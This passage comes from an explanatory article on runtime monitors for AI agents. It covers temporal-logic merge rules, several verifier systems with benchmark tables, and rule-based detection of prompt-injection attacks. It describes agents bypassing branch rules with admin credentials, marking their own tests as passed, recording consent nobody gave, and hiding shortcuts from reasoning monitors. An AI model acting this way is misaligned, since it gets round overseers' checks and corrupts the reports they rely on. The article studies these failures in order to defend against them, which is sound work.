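### What to do with a verdict

A monitor that returns F can simply record the violation. Leucker and Schallhart use the term "runtime verification" only for this kind of detection and treat any intervention as an addition to it. If the monitor observed the date library without intervening, the maintainers would learn about commit 2 after the merge.

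To block the merge, the monitor must get the request before GitHub carries it out. In Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a monitor stops the whole program when its next step would violate the policy. With an agent, the monitor can refuse only the merge and report that commit 2 needs tests and an approval, so that the agent can ask Ana for another review. Schneider found that letting monitors notify the program instead of stopping it doesn't increase the range of policies they can enforce. But an agent that is notified may still finish its task.

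*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent, roll back its action or refer the problem to a person. A rollback happens after the action has taken effect, so for commit 2 it would revert the merge but couldn't recall copies users had already downloaded.

### What the check depends on

The formula prevents bad merges only if every merge goes through the check. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The rule has to cover every way to send a message, and there may be many, some of them deep inside the system. Code can likewise enter a branch through the merge button, an automatic merge or a direct push. By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to people with admin permission, so an agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to bypass a rule that would stop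 it under its own login.

The check also needs a complete record that the agent can't falsify. Unless a project specifies which app must report a test result, GitHub lets any person or program with write permission set it. An agent with that permission could mark its own commit as passed without running any tests. In Anthropic's incidents, a monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated, which is another reason to base verdicts on events that other programs record. The enterprise monitor uses an append-only store, which accepts new events but doesn't allow changes to old ones and reveals any tampering.

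Missing events can be as harmful as false ones. Suppose the maintainers rewrote the formula to apply only to merges of commits with an earlier push event, and to take the author's name from that event. If the push event were missing, the left side of the arrow would be false, so the merge would satisfy the rule even without tests or approval. Kekatos and colleagues found that the recorded agent runs in public benchmarks rarely include approvals.

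Even with perfect records, a formula may not capture what its authors meant. If the tests pass on commit 2 but fail when someone repeats them, ◆ passed(2) remains true. If Ana approves commit 2 and then withdraws the approval, ◆ approved(2, Ana) remains true as well. The maintainers can fix the second problem by replacing ◆ approved(*c*, *m*) with

¬withdrawn(*c*, *m*) S approved(*c*, *m*)

Here ¬ means "not" and S means "since", so the maintainer must have approved the commit and not withdrawn the approval since. "Passed" also needs a careful definition, because GitHub lets a merge proceed if a required test was skipped. If Ana asked the agent to write the fix, her approval satisfies the formula even though no second person has looked at the code.

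Schneider advises testing a formal rule as one would test a program. The maintainers could try theirs on invented traces, including some that should fail. They should also include merges that should succeed, because a monitor that blocked everything would never let a violation through. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore require a monitor both to prevent every violation and to leave compliant runs alone.

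A monitor has to check an action before it takes effect. In Basin and colleagues' account, the monitor adds the next action to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would still comply. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to tool calls. One of its rules allows a customer-service agent to look up an order only after it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order belongs to them. The system checks a proposed lookup before the tool runs, so a violation doesn't expose the order. For a merge, the check and the action must also refer to the same commit. Otherwise the agent could push commit 3 after the monitor has approved commit 2 but before GitHub completes the merge.

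### When the verdict is "unknown"

The verdict U can have two different causes. The merge rule applies to the whole run, so even after a hundred proper merges a monitor can't return T, because the next merge might violate the rule. This uncertainty is about the future and is no reason to block the current merge. But if the testing service is offline and the monitor can't check whether commit 2 passed, the uncertainty is about the current merge. The safe response is to hold the merge until the result arrives or a person decides. If the monitor treated a missing result as permission, an attacker could get past it by disabling the testing service.

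Some facts remain uncertain however long the monitor waits. For example, a scanner for personal data or passwords may miss some. To account for this, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action violates the policy in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. Suppose two scanners check a comment and each misses 5% of passwords. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same password only 0.25% of the time. But if both fail on the same disguised passwords, the figure could be as high as 5%. The bound holds however the errors are related, so here it would be 5%. The maintainers would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

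### Which actions have to wait

Checking every action before it happens makes an agent slower. If a run includes 200 tool calls and each check takes three seconds, holding every call would add ten minutes. If only two calls have irreversible effects, holding just those two would add six seconds.

The other 198 checks can run in parallel with the agent's work. If the agent edits a file on its own branch and the monitor finds a violation two calls later, the system can restore the file and discard the work that followed. That delay wastes a few seconds of work, but a late verdict on a published package may do much more damage. In Bhat and colleagues' system, only tool calls that write data have to wait for a verdict.

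Developers have to classify each action by everything it triggers. If a push starts a workflow that publishes a website, a monitor running in parallel might not finish its check until after the website has changed. If the maintainers don't know what an action will trigger, they should make it wait until the check is done.

Reading a file doesn't change the repository, but it can affect which later actions are safe. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file needs a monitor with two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", where it allows messages, and moves permanently to "file read" after the first read, where it blocks them. In the GitLost demonstration, such a monitor would have let the agent read the private repository but blocked its public comment. Even if the monitor never blocks a read, it must record each one before allowing or blocking the next message.

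Schneider explains that a monitor can't enforce the exact policy "no secret information gets out". Whether a comment reveals something about a private file depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check, such as the two-state rule. That rule blocks some harmless comments, as does the write rule of information flow control.

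### Promises that a monitor cannot check

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish rules that forbid an event from rules that promise one. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens. Here *P* is the set of all runs that satisfy the property, σ is an infinite run, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> is its first *i* steps. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ outside *P*,

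there is an *i* such that σ<sub>*i*</sub>β ∉ *P* for every continuation β.

So every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which the run cannot become compliant again. The merge rule is a safety property, and in the example the violation would occur at the merge of commit 2.

A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens. For every finite beginning α of a run,

there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

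"The leap-day report will eventually get a reply" is a liveness property. The monitor can return T if a reply appears, but it can never return F, even after a month without one, because it has observed only a finite run and a reply could still come later.

A deadline makes the promise checkable. If the rule is "the report will get a reply within 24 hours", the monitor can return F once 24 hours pass without a reply. But it can't prevent the violation by blocking an action, because the violation happens when time passes. Basin and colleagues therefore separate actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A rule against merging for an hour after a failed release is enforceable because the monitor only has to refuse merges during that hour.

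The end of a run can also serve as a deadline. If a workflow is supposed to post a comment before it finishes and doesn't, the monitor can report that the run failed, even though a later run may still post the comment. An agent that does nothing never breaks a prohibition, so maintainers also need to check whether it has done its job.

### Permission, procedure and correctness

Three claims about the merge of commit 2 are easy to confuse:

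| Claim | Evidence needed | Is it true of commit 2? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had permission to merge | Its credentials and the branch settings at the time | Yes, if it could merge approved pull requests and the settings kept Ana's approval valid |
| The agent followed the procedure | A trustworthy record, checked against the maintainers' rule | No, because commit 2 had no test result or approval of its own |
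| The code is correct | Tests, review and experience of using the code | Nobody knows yet |

The new time-zone code might work perfectly even if the agent didn't follow the procedure. Bhat and colleagues point out a similar case in τ²-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Its written policy requires an agent to make certain checks before changing a customer's mobile data plan. But task accuracy depends only on whether the agent makes the right change, so an agent can skip the checks and still get full marks for accuracy.

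Following the procedure doesn't guarantee correct code either. Commit 1 satisfied the whole rule because it passed its tests and Ana approved it. Its code could still wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year if neither Ana nor the tests checked that year.

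## Can an agent be checked and corrected while it is still working?

The merge rule fits into one formula, but somebody had to write that formula, and a project may have dozens of rules written in ordinary prose. In interwhen, the library that Sharma presented, a language model turns these rules into programs that check and correct the agent during a run. Bhat and colleagues divide this process into an offline phase, which happens once for each policy, and an online phase, which happens in every run.

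### From a written policy to a program

In the offline phase, a developer gives a strong language model the policy, a task description and a list of the agent's tools. The model extracts the rules, then writes a *verifier* for each one and a map of which verifiers to run at which point. Bhat and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, and this phase cost about $2 for the telecom part of τ²-bench, whose policy has 20 rules.

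One of their examples is a shop's rule that the refund for a cancelled order must go back to the payment source. The verifier is a short function that takes the order number, the payment source and the proposed refund target, and returns F if the source and target differ. The map links it to the tool `cancel_order`, so it runs whenever the agent tries to cancel an order.

A Python function is enough for a rule like this. For a logic puzzle, where a partial answer must satisfy many clues at once, the verifier can use z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. The third option is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With Lean, the model also writes a formal statement of the rule and a proof that the verifier matches it.

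### What happens during a run

The online phase works as follows:

1. The agent's model begins the task, writing its reasoning and tool calls as usual.
2. interwhen watches for signs that a step has ended, such as a tool call, a paragraph break or the words "But wait". In the puzzle tests, it polled the text after every 40 paragraph breaks.
3. It extracts the values that the verifiers need. An ordinary parser reads the name and details of a tool call. To get values out of free text, interwhen *forks* the model: it starts a second copy from the same point and asks that copy to report, for example, its current position in a maze.
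4. The relevant verifiers run while the original model keeps writing. Only calls that write data have to wait for the verdict.
5. If every verdict is T or U, the run continues. If one is F, interwhen stops the model, deletes everything it wrote after the fork, adds an explanation of the error and lets it resume from there.
6. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

Bhat and colleagues' earlier version required the model to write its reasoning in a set format that a program could parse. Forking lets the model reason in its own way because the request for values never appears in the main run.

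Step 5 deletes text but doesn't undo the agent's actions, so write calls have to wait. If the agent has already sent an email, deleting the call only erases the agent's record of sending it.

The method is less cautious about missing values. When the extractor can't find a value, the verifier returns U and the model continues as if there were no check. That does little harm in a maze, but a merge should wait until the test result is available.

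### When a correction helps

Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model to work out when such corrections make an agent more compliant. Suppose a compliant run breaks a rule at the next step with probability δ, and a non-compliant run recovers unaided with probability γ. Without verifiers, the probability *q* of being compliant changes at each step according to

*q*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − δ)*q*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(1 − *q*<sub>*t*</sub>).

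With verifiers, *a* takes the place of 1 − δ, and *b* takes the place of γ:

*a* = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ<sub>safe</sub>

*b* = βφ<sub>fix</sub> + (1 − β)γ

Here β is the chance that the verifiers catch a violation, and φ<sub>fix</sub> is the chance that the feedback then repairs it. β′ is the chance that the verifiers do not flag a compliant step, and φ<sub>safe</sub> is the chance that a run stays compliant after a false alarm.

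Missed violations can't make compliance worse than it would be without verifiers, as long as feedback repairs errors at least as often as the agent would by itself, but false alarms can. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at 5% of steps, the verifiers wrongly object to 10% of its compliant steps, and it stays compliant after only 80% of those objections. Then *a* is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935, so the risk at each compliant step rises from 5% to 6.5%. Corrections still help in the long run if they repair enough violations to outweigh the added risk.

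For two telecom rules that a program could check entirely from the logs, the researchers found that every violation was detected, there were no false alarms, and every repair succeeded. Compliance with those rules rose from 62% to 100%. Rules that depend on the meaning of a conversation are probably harder to check.

### The eight benchmarks

In three of the benchmarks, agents call tools to handle customer service (τ²-bench), book travel (VitaBench) or carry out tasks with hidden dangers (AgentSafetyBench). In the other five, a model solves mazes, map questions, and arithmetic and logic puzzles, or writes short Lean programs and specifications. The results below are for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, except on VitaBench, where the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column compares the model's output with that of a run without verifiers.

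| Benchmark | Score without interwhen | Score with interwhen | Tokens, compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom, agent alone | 32.2% | 87.7% | 97% |
| τ²-bench telecom, with a simulated customer | 24.6% | 55.3% | 105% |
| τ²-bench retail | 34.2% | 44.7% | Not reported |
| VitaBench | 17.0% | 23.0% | Not available |
| AgentSafetyBench (safety score) | 48.8% | 72.3% | 132% |
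| Maze | 88.5% | 97.7% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 84.7% | 153% |
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| ZebraLogic | 95.5% | 98.5% | 109% |
| Verina, writing code | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% |
| Verina, writing specifications | 25.4% | 37.0% | 127% |

In Game of 24, where the model combines four numbers to make 24, interwhen stops the model once a verifier confirms a correct expression, which saves tokens. Bhat and colleagues think feedback kept the agent from repeating itself on the telecom tasks. Their experiments shared servers, so they didn't publish running times, and token counts are the only measure of how much checking slows an agent down.

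Other ways of using extra computation did worse on most of the problems that didn't involve tools. On Verina's coding tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 56.6% when it wrote four complete answers and picked the best, which used four times as many tokens as an ordinary run. *Tree of Thoughts*, which explores several partial solutions and keeps the most promising, scored 51.9% and used almost 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary run.

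Part of interwhen's advantage might come simply from having good verifiers. To test this, the researchers gave the same verifiers to a system that checks only finished answers, and allowed each system up to four attempts:

| Benchmark | Checking finished answers only | Checking during the run as well |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Verina, writing code | 64.0% | 76.5% |
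| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Checking during the run helps most when the final answer contains little to check. The answer to a maze question is a single letter, and the system that checked only final answers used no more tokens on mazes than an ordinary run, which suggests that it hardly ever rejected an answer. In Game of 24, a program can fully check the finished expression, so earlier checks save tokens but don't improve accuracy.

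### Rules missing from the policy

The agent rose from 32% to 87.7% on the telecom tasks, but it reached only 42.1% with verifiers based on the written policy alone.

The researchers then ran the agent on ten practice tasks and looked for rules missing from the policy. In one case, the policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of mobile data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. They added such rules to the policy and regenerated the verifiers, which raised the score to 71.1%. The practice tasks were separate from the test tasks, but this step still fitted the verifiers to the benchmark's scoring.

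A third kind of verifier brought the score to 87.7%. A small model lists the actions that the customer's request calls for, and the verifier checks that the agent has taken them before the conversation ends. This catches an agent that breaks no rules because it does nothing. With this verifier alone, the score was only 38.7%.

The same verifiers also helped other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1% to 84.3% on the telecom tasks, and GPT-5.4 Mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. On VitaBench, the larger GPT-5.4 gained less than three points.

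Vague policies led to too much blocking. AgentSafetyBench lists "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information" as one danger, but doesn't specify what information is necessary. The generated verifiers were cautious, and the agent's helpfulness on tasks it could complete safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%. Many rules in contributor guides, such as "keep pull requests small", are just as vague.

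### What a Lean proof covers

A Lean verifier has three parts: a formal statement of the rule, a program that returns true or false, and a proof that the program returns true exactly when the statement holds. The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests could do. If the model makes a mistake in the program, the proof fails and the model has to try again. On the telecom tasks, the automatically proved verifiers reached 83.8%, close to the 87.7% reached by Python verifiers that people had checked.

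The proof doesn't show that the formal statement means the same as the policy. Bhat and colleagues had a person compare all 20 telecom rules with their formal versions and found no mismatches, but such mismatches are easy to miss. In the May talk about Bhat and colleagues' system, Sharma said that a refund must go to the original payment method. The benchmark's retail policy also allows an existing gift card, so a verifier that enforced Sharma's shortened rule exactly would reject some legitimate refunds. Kamath and colleagues formalised the same policy for their own system, and their formula accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name without checking that the card already exists. Lean could prove a program correct for either version, even though neither fully matches the policy.

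The values that reach the program may also be wrong. If the extractor reports the wrong payment source, a proven verifier will correctly compare the wrong things. Bhat and colleagues measured how often this happens:

| Source of the values | Values or calls checked | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text in mazes | About 12,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Structured tool calls | 14,587 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers' messages | 398 | 0 | 0 |

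These rates are low, but the researchers don't report testing the extractor on messages written to mislead it. In a public repository, a stranger could post such a message. The extractor is a language model, so it may be open to prompt injection like any other.

The proof also doesn't show that the map runs the verifier at every relevant moment, or that the policy contains every rule it should. Bhat and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work to be this second problem, catching violations of rules that nobody wrote down.

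### Adding a model's judgement

Some facts aren't in any structured record. For example, only the conversation shows whether a customer asked to cancel a flight or just asked what cancelling would cost. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which uses code to check the facts in tool records and a second model to check the rest.

JevAct checks two kinds of action before they happen: calls that change data, and *hand-offs*, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or gives up. Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy in advance into yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and code for dates, amounts and counts. For example, an airline agent's cancellation needs a yes to "Did the user actually request to cancel this reservation (not just inquire about it)?"

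During the run, a *decision model* called Kev answers the questions by returning only a probability for each possible answer. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so the agent gets the benefit of the doubt. If the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule, JevAct discards the proposed call and sends the agent an explanation of the problem. The agent may revise a data-changing call twice. After that, its next proposal goes through without any check. A mistaken check therefore can't block the agent indefinitely, but an agent can also get a forbidden call through by persisting.

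On the telecom tasks, all eight agents improved. The share of tasks they solved in all three of three attempts rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On the 50 airline tasks, the results were mixed:

| Agent's model | Solved at least once in three attempts, without → with JevAct | Solved all three times, without → with JevAct |
|---|---|---|
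| GPT-4.1 | 66% → 82% | 36% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% → 92% | 72% → 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% → 70% | 48% → 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% → 66% | 42% → 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% → 90% | 74% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% → 90% | 68% → 66% |

Each task accounts for two percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one to four tasks. JevAct also rarely intervened with some agents, sending back only three proposals per hundred airline runs for Qwen3.8-27B.

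Some of the improvement may come from giving the agent a second chance, whatever the verdict. To test this, the researchers sent back every data-changing call once without judging it. GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from that, but gpt-oss-120b gained as much as it did from the real checks. In a separate trial with GPT-4.1, the code checks alone raised success on airline tasks from 50% to 68%, the questions alone raised it to 57%, and the two together raised it to 72%.

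Kev misses many wrong calls. On 260 airline calls that the researchers had labelled as right or wrong, it caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones and objected to 2 of the 159 right ones. A stricter threshold wouldn't catch them all, because 42 of the wrong calls failed none of the compiled questions. The questions describe the policy, and an agent can follow the policy and still book the wrong flight. The telecom gains are also less certain than they look, because they disappeared when a different model played the customer.

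Kev's main advantage is its price. The researchers estimate that checking an airline task with Kev costs less than a fifth of a cent, compared with one to two cents for a commercial language model that writes out its answers.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks a tool call before the model has finished its turn. A developer writes the rules in a small language with terms such as *Before*, *After* and *Forall*. Agent-C translates them into first-order logic and gives them to z3, together with the record of the run so far and the proposed call. If Ψ stands for the rules and τ′ for the record with the new call added, the call may proceed only if

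τ′ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable,

which means that the run could still continue in some way that obeys every rule. So an agent may open a file under a rule that it must later close it. If it tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

When a call fails the check, Agent-C makes the model write a different one. With open models, Agent-C has access to the probability of every possible next token, which lets it return to the start of the call and try an alternative. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with models such as GPT-5 it has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with a small Qwen3 model on retail tasks, returning to the start of the call used 40% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt, and the agent completed 42% of tasks instead of 37%.

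Agent-C also gets many of its facts more directly than interwhen does. Each tool's developers supply functions that look up its data, such as how a customer paid for an order, so no language model has to extract it from the conversation. Customer consent is an exception. The researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed` to record that the customer has agreed to a change, but the agent calls this tool itself and could presumably satisfy the rule by recording consent that the customer never gave.

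The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. *Conformance* is the share of runs that follow the policy, and *utility* the share that follow it and also complete the task:

| Agent and tasks | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
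| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules, so its perfect conformance scores show that the software works as designed, but not that the rules are right. The utility scores are more informative, because they show that the agents still did their jobs, and usually did them better. An older rule-based system, AgentSpec, completed slightly more airline tasks with Qwen3-32B (38.7%) but followed the policy in only 79.3% of runs.

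In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules, for example by sending a refund to the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what this customer wanted in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. On ordinary tasks, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

The three systems differ most in what they do when they are unsure or when the agent keeps failing:

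| | interwhen | JevAct | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Reasoning steps and tool calls | Data-changing calls and hand-offs | Every tool call |
| What decides | Generated programs | Generated code and a decision model | A logic solver |
| If it can't reach a verdict | The run continues | The call goes through | It rejects the call |
| If the agent keeps failing | No answer | The next proposal goes through unchecked | No call, and the agent gets an error message |

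Agent-C's choices are the safest for an action that can't be undone, such as publishing a package. An agent that labels issues could reasonably use JevAct's choices, since a maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds.

### Is written reasoning good evidence?

interwhen can check a model's reasoning as well as its tool calls, which assumes that the reasoning has something to do with what the model will do next. In the puzzles it often does. Bhat and colleagues replayed saved maze runs with and without the first piece of feedback and measured how likely the model was to give the right answer at that point. Its probability rose from 40% to 88%. A model solving a maze also has no reason to hide a wrong turn.

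An agent's reasoning may leave out what a verifier is looking for. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training accident at Google in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had partly learned to stop writing about shortcuts, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought it more honest than it was. Dragan and Popa give this case as an example of why Google doesn't deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

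Feedback from interwhen adds a message to one run without changing the model, so even repeated corrections don't teach the agent to hide anything. Training does change the model, so a habit of concealment learned that way carries over to every later task. A developer could create that habit by later training the model on interwhen runs and rewarding it for triggering fewer alarms, because the model could earn the reward by leaving things out of its reasoning.

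A model may also be able to hide its intentions without such an accident. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to. Doing so makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which offers some protection. In Anthropic's incidents, a monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's actions once the monitor could no longer read the model's reasoning.

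These findings support checking tool calls directly. An agent can write that it will wait for approval and then merge anyway, but it can't merge through its tools without making a call. The call has a name and fixed fields that an ordinary program can read, and the harness receives it before running it. JevAct and Agent-C work at this point, as did interwhen in its agent benchmarks, where the verifiers used tool calls and their results.

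A verifier can't always tell from a call what it will do, however. The meaning of `cancel_order` is clear, but coding agents do much of their work through a general command line. A call to run `build.sh` doesn't show what the script does, and the agent may have just written the script itself. The verifier would have to read the script, restrict what it can access, or check its effects before they leave the sandbox.

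An agent's reasoning can still be useful as a warning. A written plan to delete a failing test, for example, is a good reason to stop the agent and look. But if the agent writes that all the tests pass, a verifier should still check the testing service's results.

### One repository rule, step by step

None of these evaluations involves a repository. The closest is Verina, one of interwhen's eight benchmarks, in which a model writes a single function or specification and the verifier checks whether it compiles. JevAct's tests cover airline and telecom customer service and a general function-calling benchmark, and Agent-C's cover shops and airlines. Customer-service agents have a written policy, a short list of tools and a database with a known correct final state. A coding agent often has none of these, so the scores don't predict how well the methods would work on GitHub.

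The steps can be applied to a repository. As an invented example, suppose the date library's contributor guide contains the sentence "Agents may open a pull request only after the tests have passed on the exact commit they propose."

In the offline phase, a model turns this rule into a function that takes the proposed commit, the last tested commit and the test result. The function returns T if the two commits match and the result is "passed", F if either condition fails, and U if a value is missing. The map links the function to the tool that opens pull requests. A maintainer reads the formal rule and confirms that "passed" doesn't include "skipped".

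An agent then starts work on the leap-day crash:

| What the agent does | What interwhen does |
|---|---|
| Fixes the crash in commit A and runs the tests, which pass | Nothing, because the rule doesn't apply yet |
| Tidies the code in commit B and writes "All tests pass, so I can open the pull request" | Nothing, because the rule concerns only the call |
| Calls the tool to open a pull request for commit B | Holds the call, reads commit B from it, and reads commit A and "passed" from the testing tool's last result |
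| Waits | Gets the verdict F, deletes the call from the record and adds "Commit B has no test result. Run the tests on it first." |
| Runs the tests on commit B and finds that the tidying broke ordinary dates | Nothing |
| Repairs the code in commit C, runs the tests, which pass, and calls the tool again | Gets the verdict T and lets the call through |

The agent's statement about the tests was true of commit A, so an extractor that relied on the agent's reasoning might have let commit B through. Deleting the call from the record didn't undo commit B. The agent repaired the code itself, but to undo a rejected step completely, the maintainers' harness would also have to restore the files.

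The rule also works only if the agent has a single way to open a pull request. An agent with write permission and a command line could open one without using the tool in the map. GitHub Agentic Workflows prevents this by giving the agent a read-only token and sending every proposed pull request through safe outputs, where a verifier could examine it before the agent finishes.

If the agent failed five corrections, it would not open a pull request. The maintainers should then get a message with the last verdict and the reason for it. Otherwise, they couldn't tell the next morning whether the agent had been blocked or had found nothing to fix.

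## Can rules about past events catch harmful sequences of actions?

In the GitLost demonstration, an agent read a private file and then posted a public comment. It had permission to do both, so only a rule that depends on the earlier read could have blocked the comment. Kekatos and colleagues ran a monitor on records of agent runs that other researchers had published, to measure how many attacks such rules catch and how often they interrupt harmless work.

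### Three sets of records and five rules

The largest set comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that agents work with as they handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Kekatos and colleagues mainly used runs by GPT-4o without any defence. Of these, 6,680 contained an attack, 1,931 of them successful, and 123 were harmless. The second set, STAC, consists of 483 attacks in which tool calls that look innocent individually lead to a harmful final step. The third, R-Judge, has 571 records, which its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

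The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices. A script sorted the tool calls by words in their names, such as "transfer" for a movement of money and "confirm" for an approval. MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal-logic formulas, then looked for violations.

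In one STAC record, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script ignores the first two calls and logs the others as an approval followed by a deletion, so MonPoly raises no alarm. This is a miss, because every STAC record is an attack. The agent had called the confirmation tool itself, and the rule didn't require a person to give the approval.

Matching words in tool names also caused errors. The first version of the script treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. But "Slack" contains "ack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Kekatos and colleagues reported fixing this error and a similar one involving tools that only read data.

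### What the rules caught

| Records | Attacks or unsafe records with an alarm | Harmless runs or safe records with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | None in the set |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

Three other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, raised alarms on exactly the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly. So MonPoly almost certainly applied the rules correctly, but the rules worked less well than their form suggests. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so every risky action counted as unapproved, and a plain list of forbidden words would have given the same results.

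Such a list can't separate an attack from ordinary work that uses the same tools. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules raised an alarm on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of harmless runs, because customers ask a banking agent to move money. On travel tasks, where agents rarely pay or send anything, the rules caught only 16.5% of attacks and raised alarms on 11.1% of harmless runs.

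The rules also missed harm that depends on the content of a text. Many unsafe R-Judge records involve bad advice, false information or a breach of privacy, none of which shows up in the order of tool calls. In another R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five rules covers this, but MonPoly caught it after the researchers wrote a rule about permanent access.

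An alarm can only prevent harm if it comes early enough:

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| Only at that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

(In seven STAC attacks, an alarm came earlier but not at the final step, so they don't count among the 347.)

A monitor that holds each call until it has checked it could also stop the attacks in the middle row, while one that checks the log afterwards would be too late. Early warnings in AgentDojo typically came just one call before the harmful one. Some were probably accidental, because these runs also contain the user's own task. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and an injected instruction later makes it pay a thief, the bill payment triggers the rule against unapproved payments.

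### About 290 false alarms for seven attacks

Most agent runs aren't attacks, so even rules that detect 70.1% of attacks can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs, of which 10 contain a successful attack and 990 are harmless. At the AgentDojo rates, the rules would catch about 7 of the attacks (0.701 × 10) and raise false alarms on about 290 of the harmless runs (0.293 × 990). Someone would have to investigate about 297 alarms to find seven attacks, and the rules would still miss the other three.

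In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a successful attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the *benign firing rate*, the share of harmless runs with an alarm, then the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here that is about 2.4%, or one alarm in 42. The figure is uncertain because AgentDojo has few harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval for the benign firing rate runs from 22.0% to 37.8%, or between 218 and 374 false alarms.

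For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm would have to fall to about 0.7%. AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs are too few to confirm that a rule has reached this level. A rule that raised no alarm on any of them might still fire on 2% or more of harmless runs in general.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules could help choose runs for a person to review, but shouldn't block actions automatically. Changing the agent's model doesn't solve the problem. Across 22 models, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

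### A rule about earlier payments

The researchers reduced false alarms by making a rule depend on the account's history. They compared two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains an invoice, and the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, an email asks the agent to pay a missing amount, and the agent sends the money to an account that is not in those transactions.

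The two runs use the same tools in the same order, so a rule about tool names can't distinguish them. In the notation of the merge rule, the new rule is

□ ∀*p* ( transfer(*p*) → ◆ known(*p*) ),

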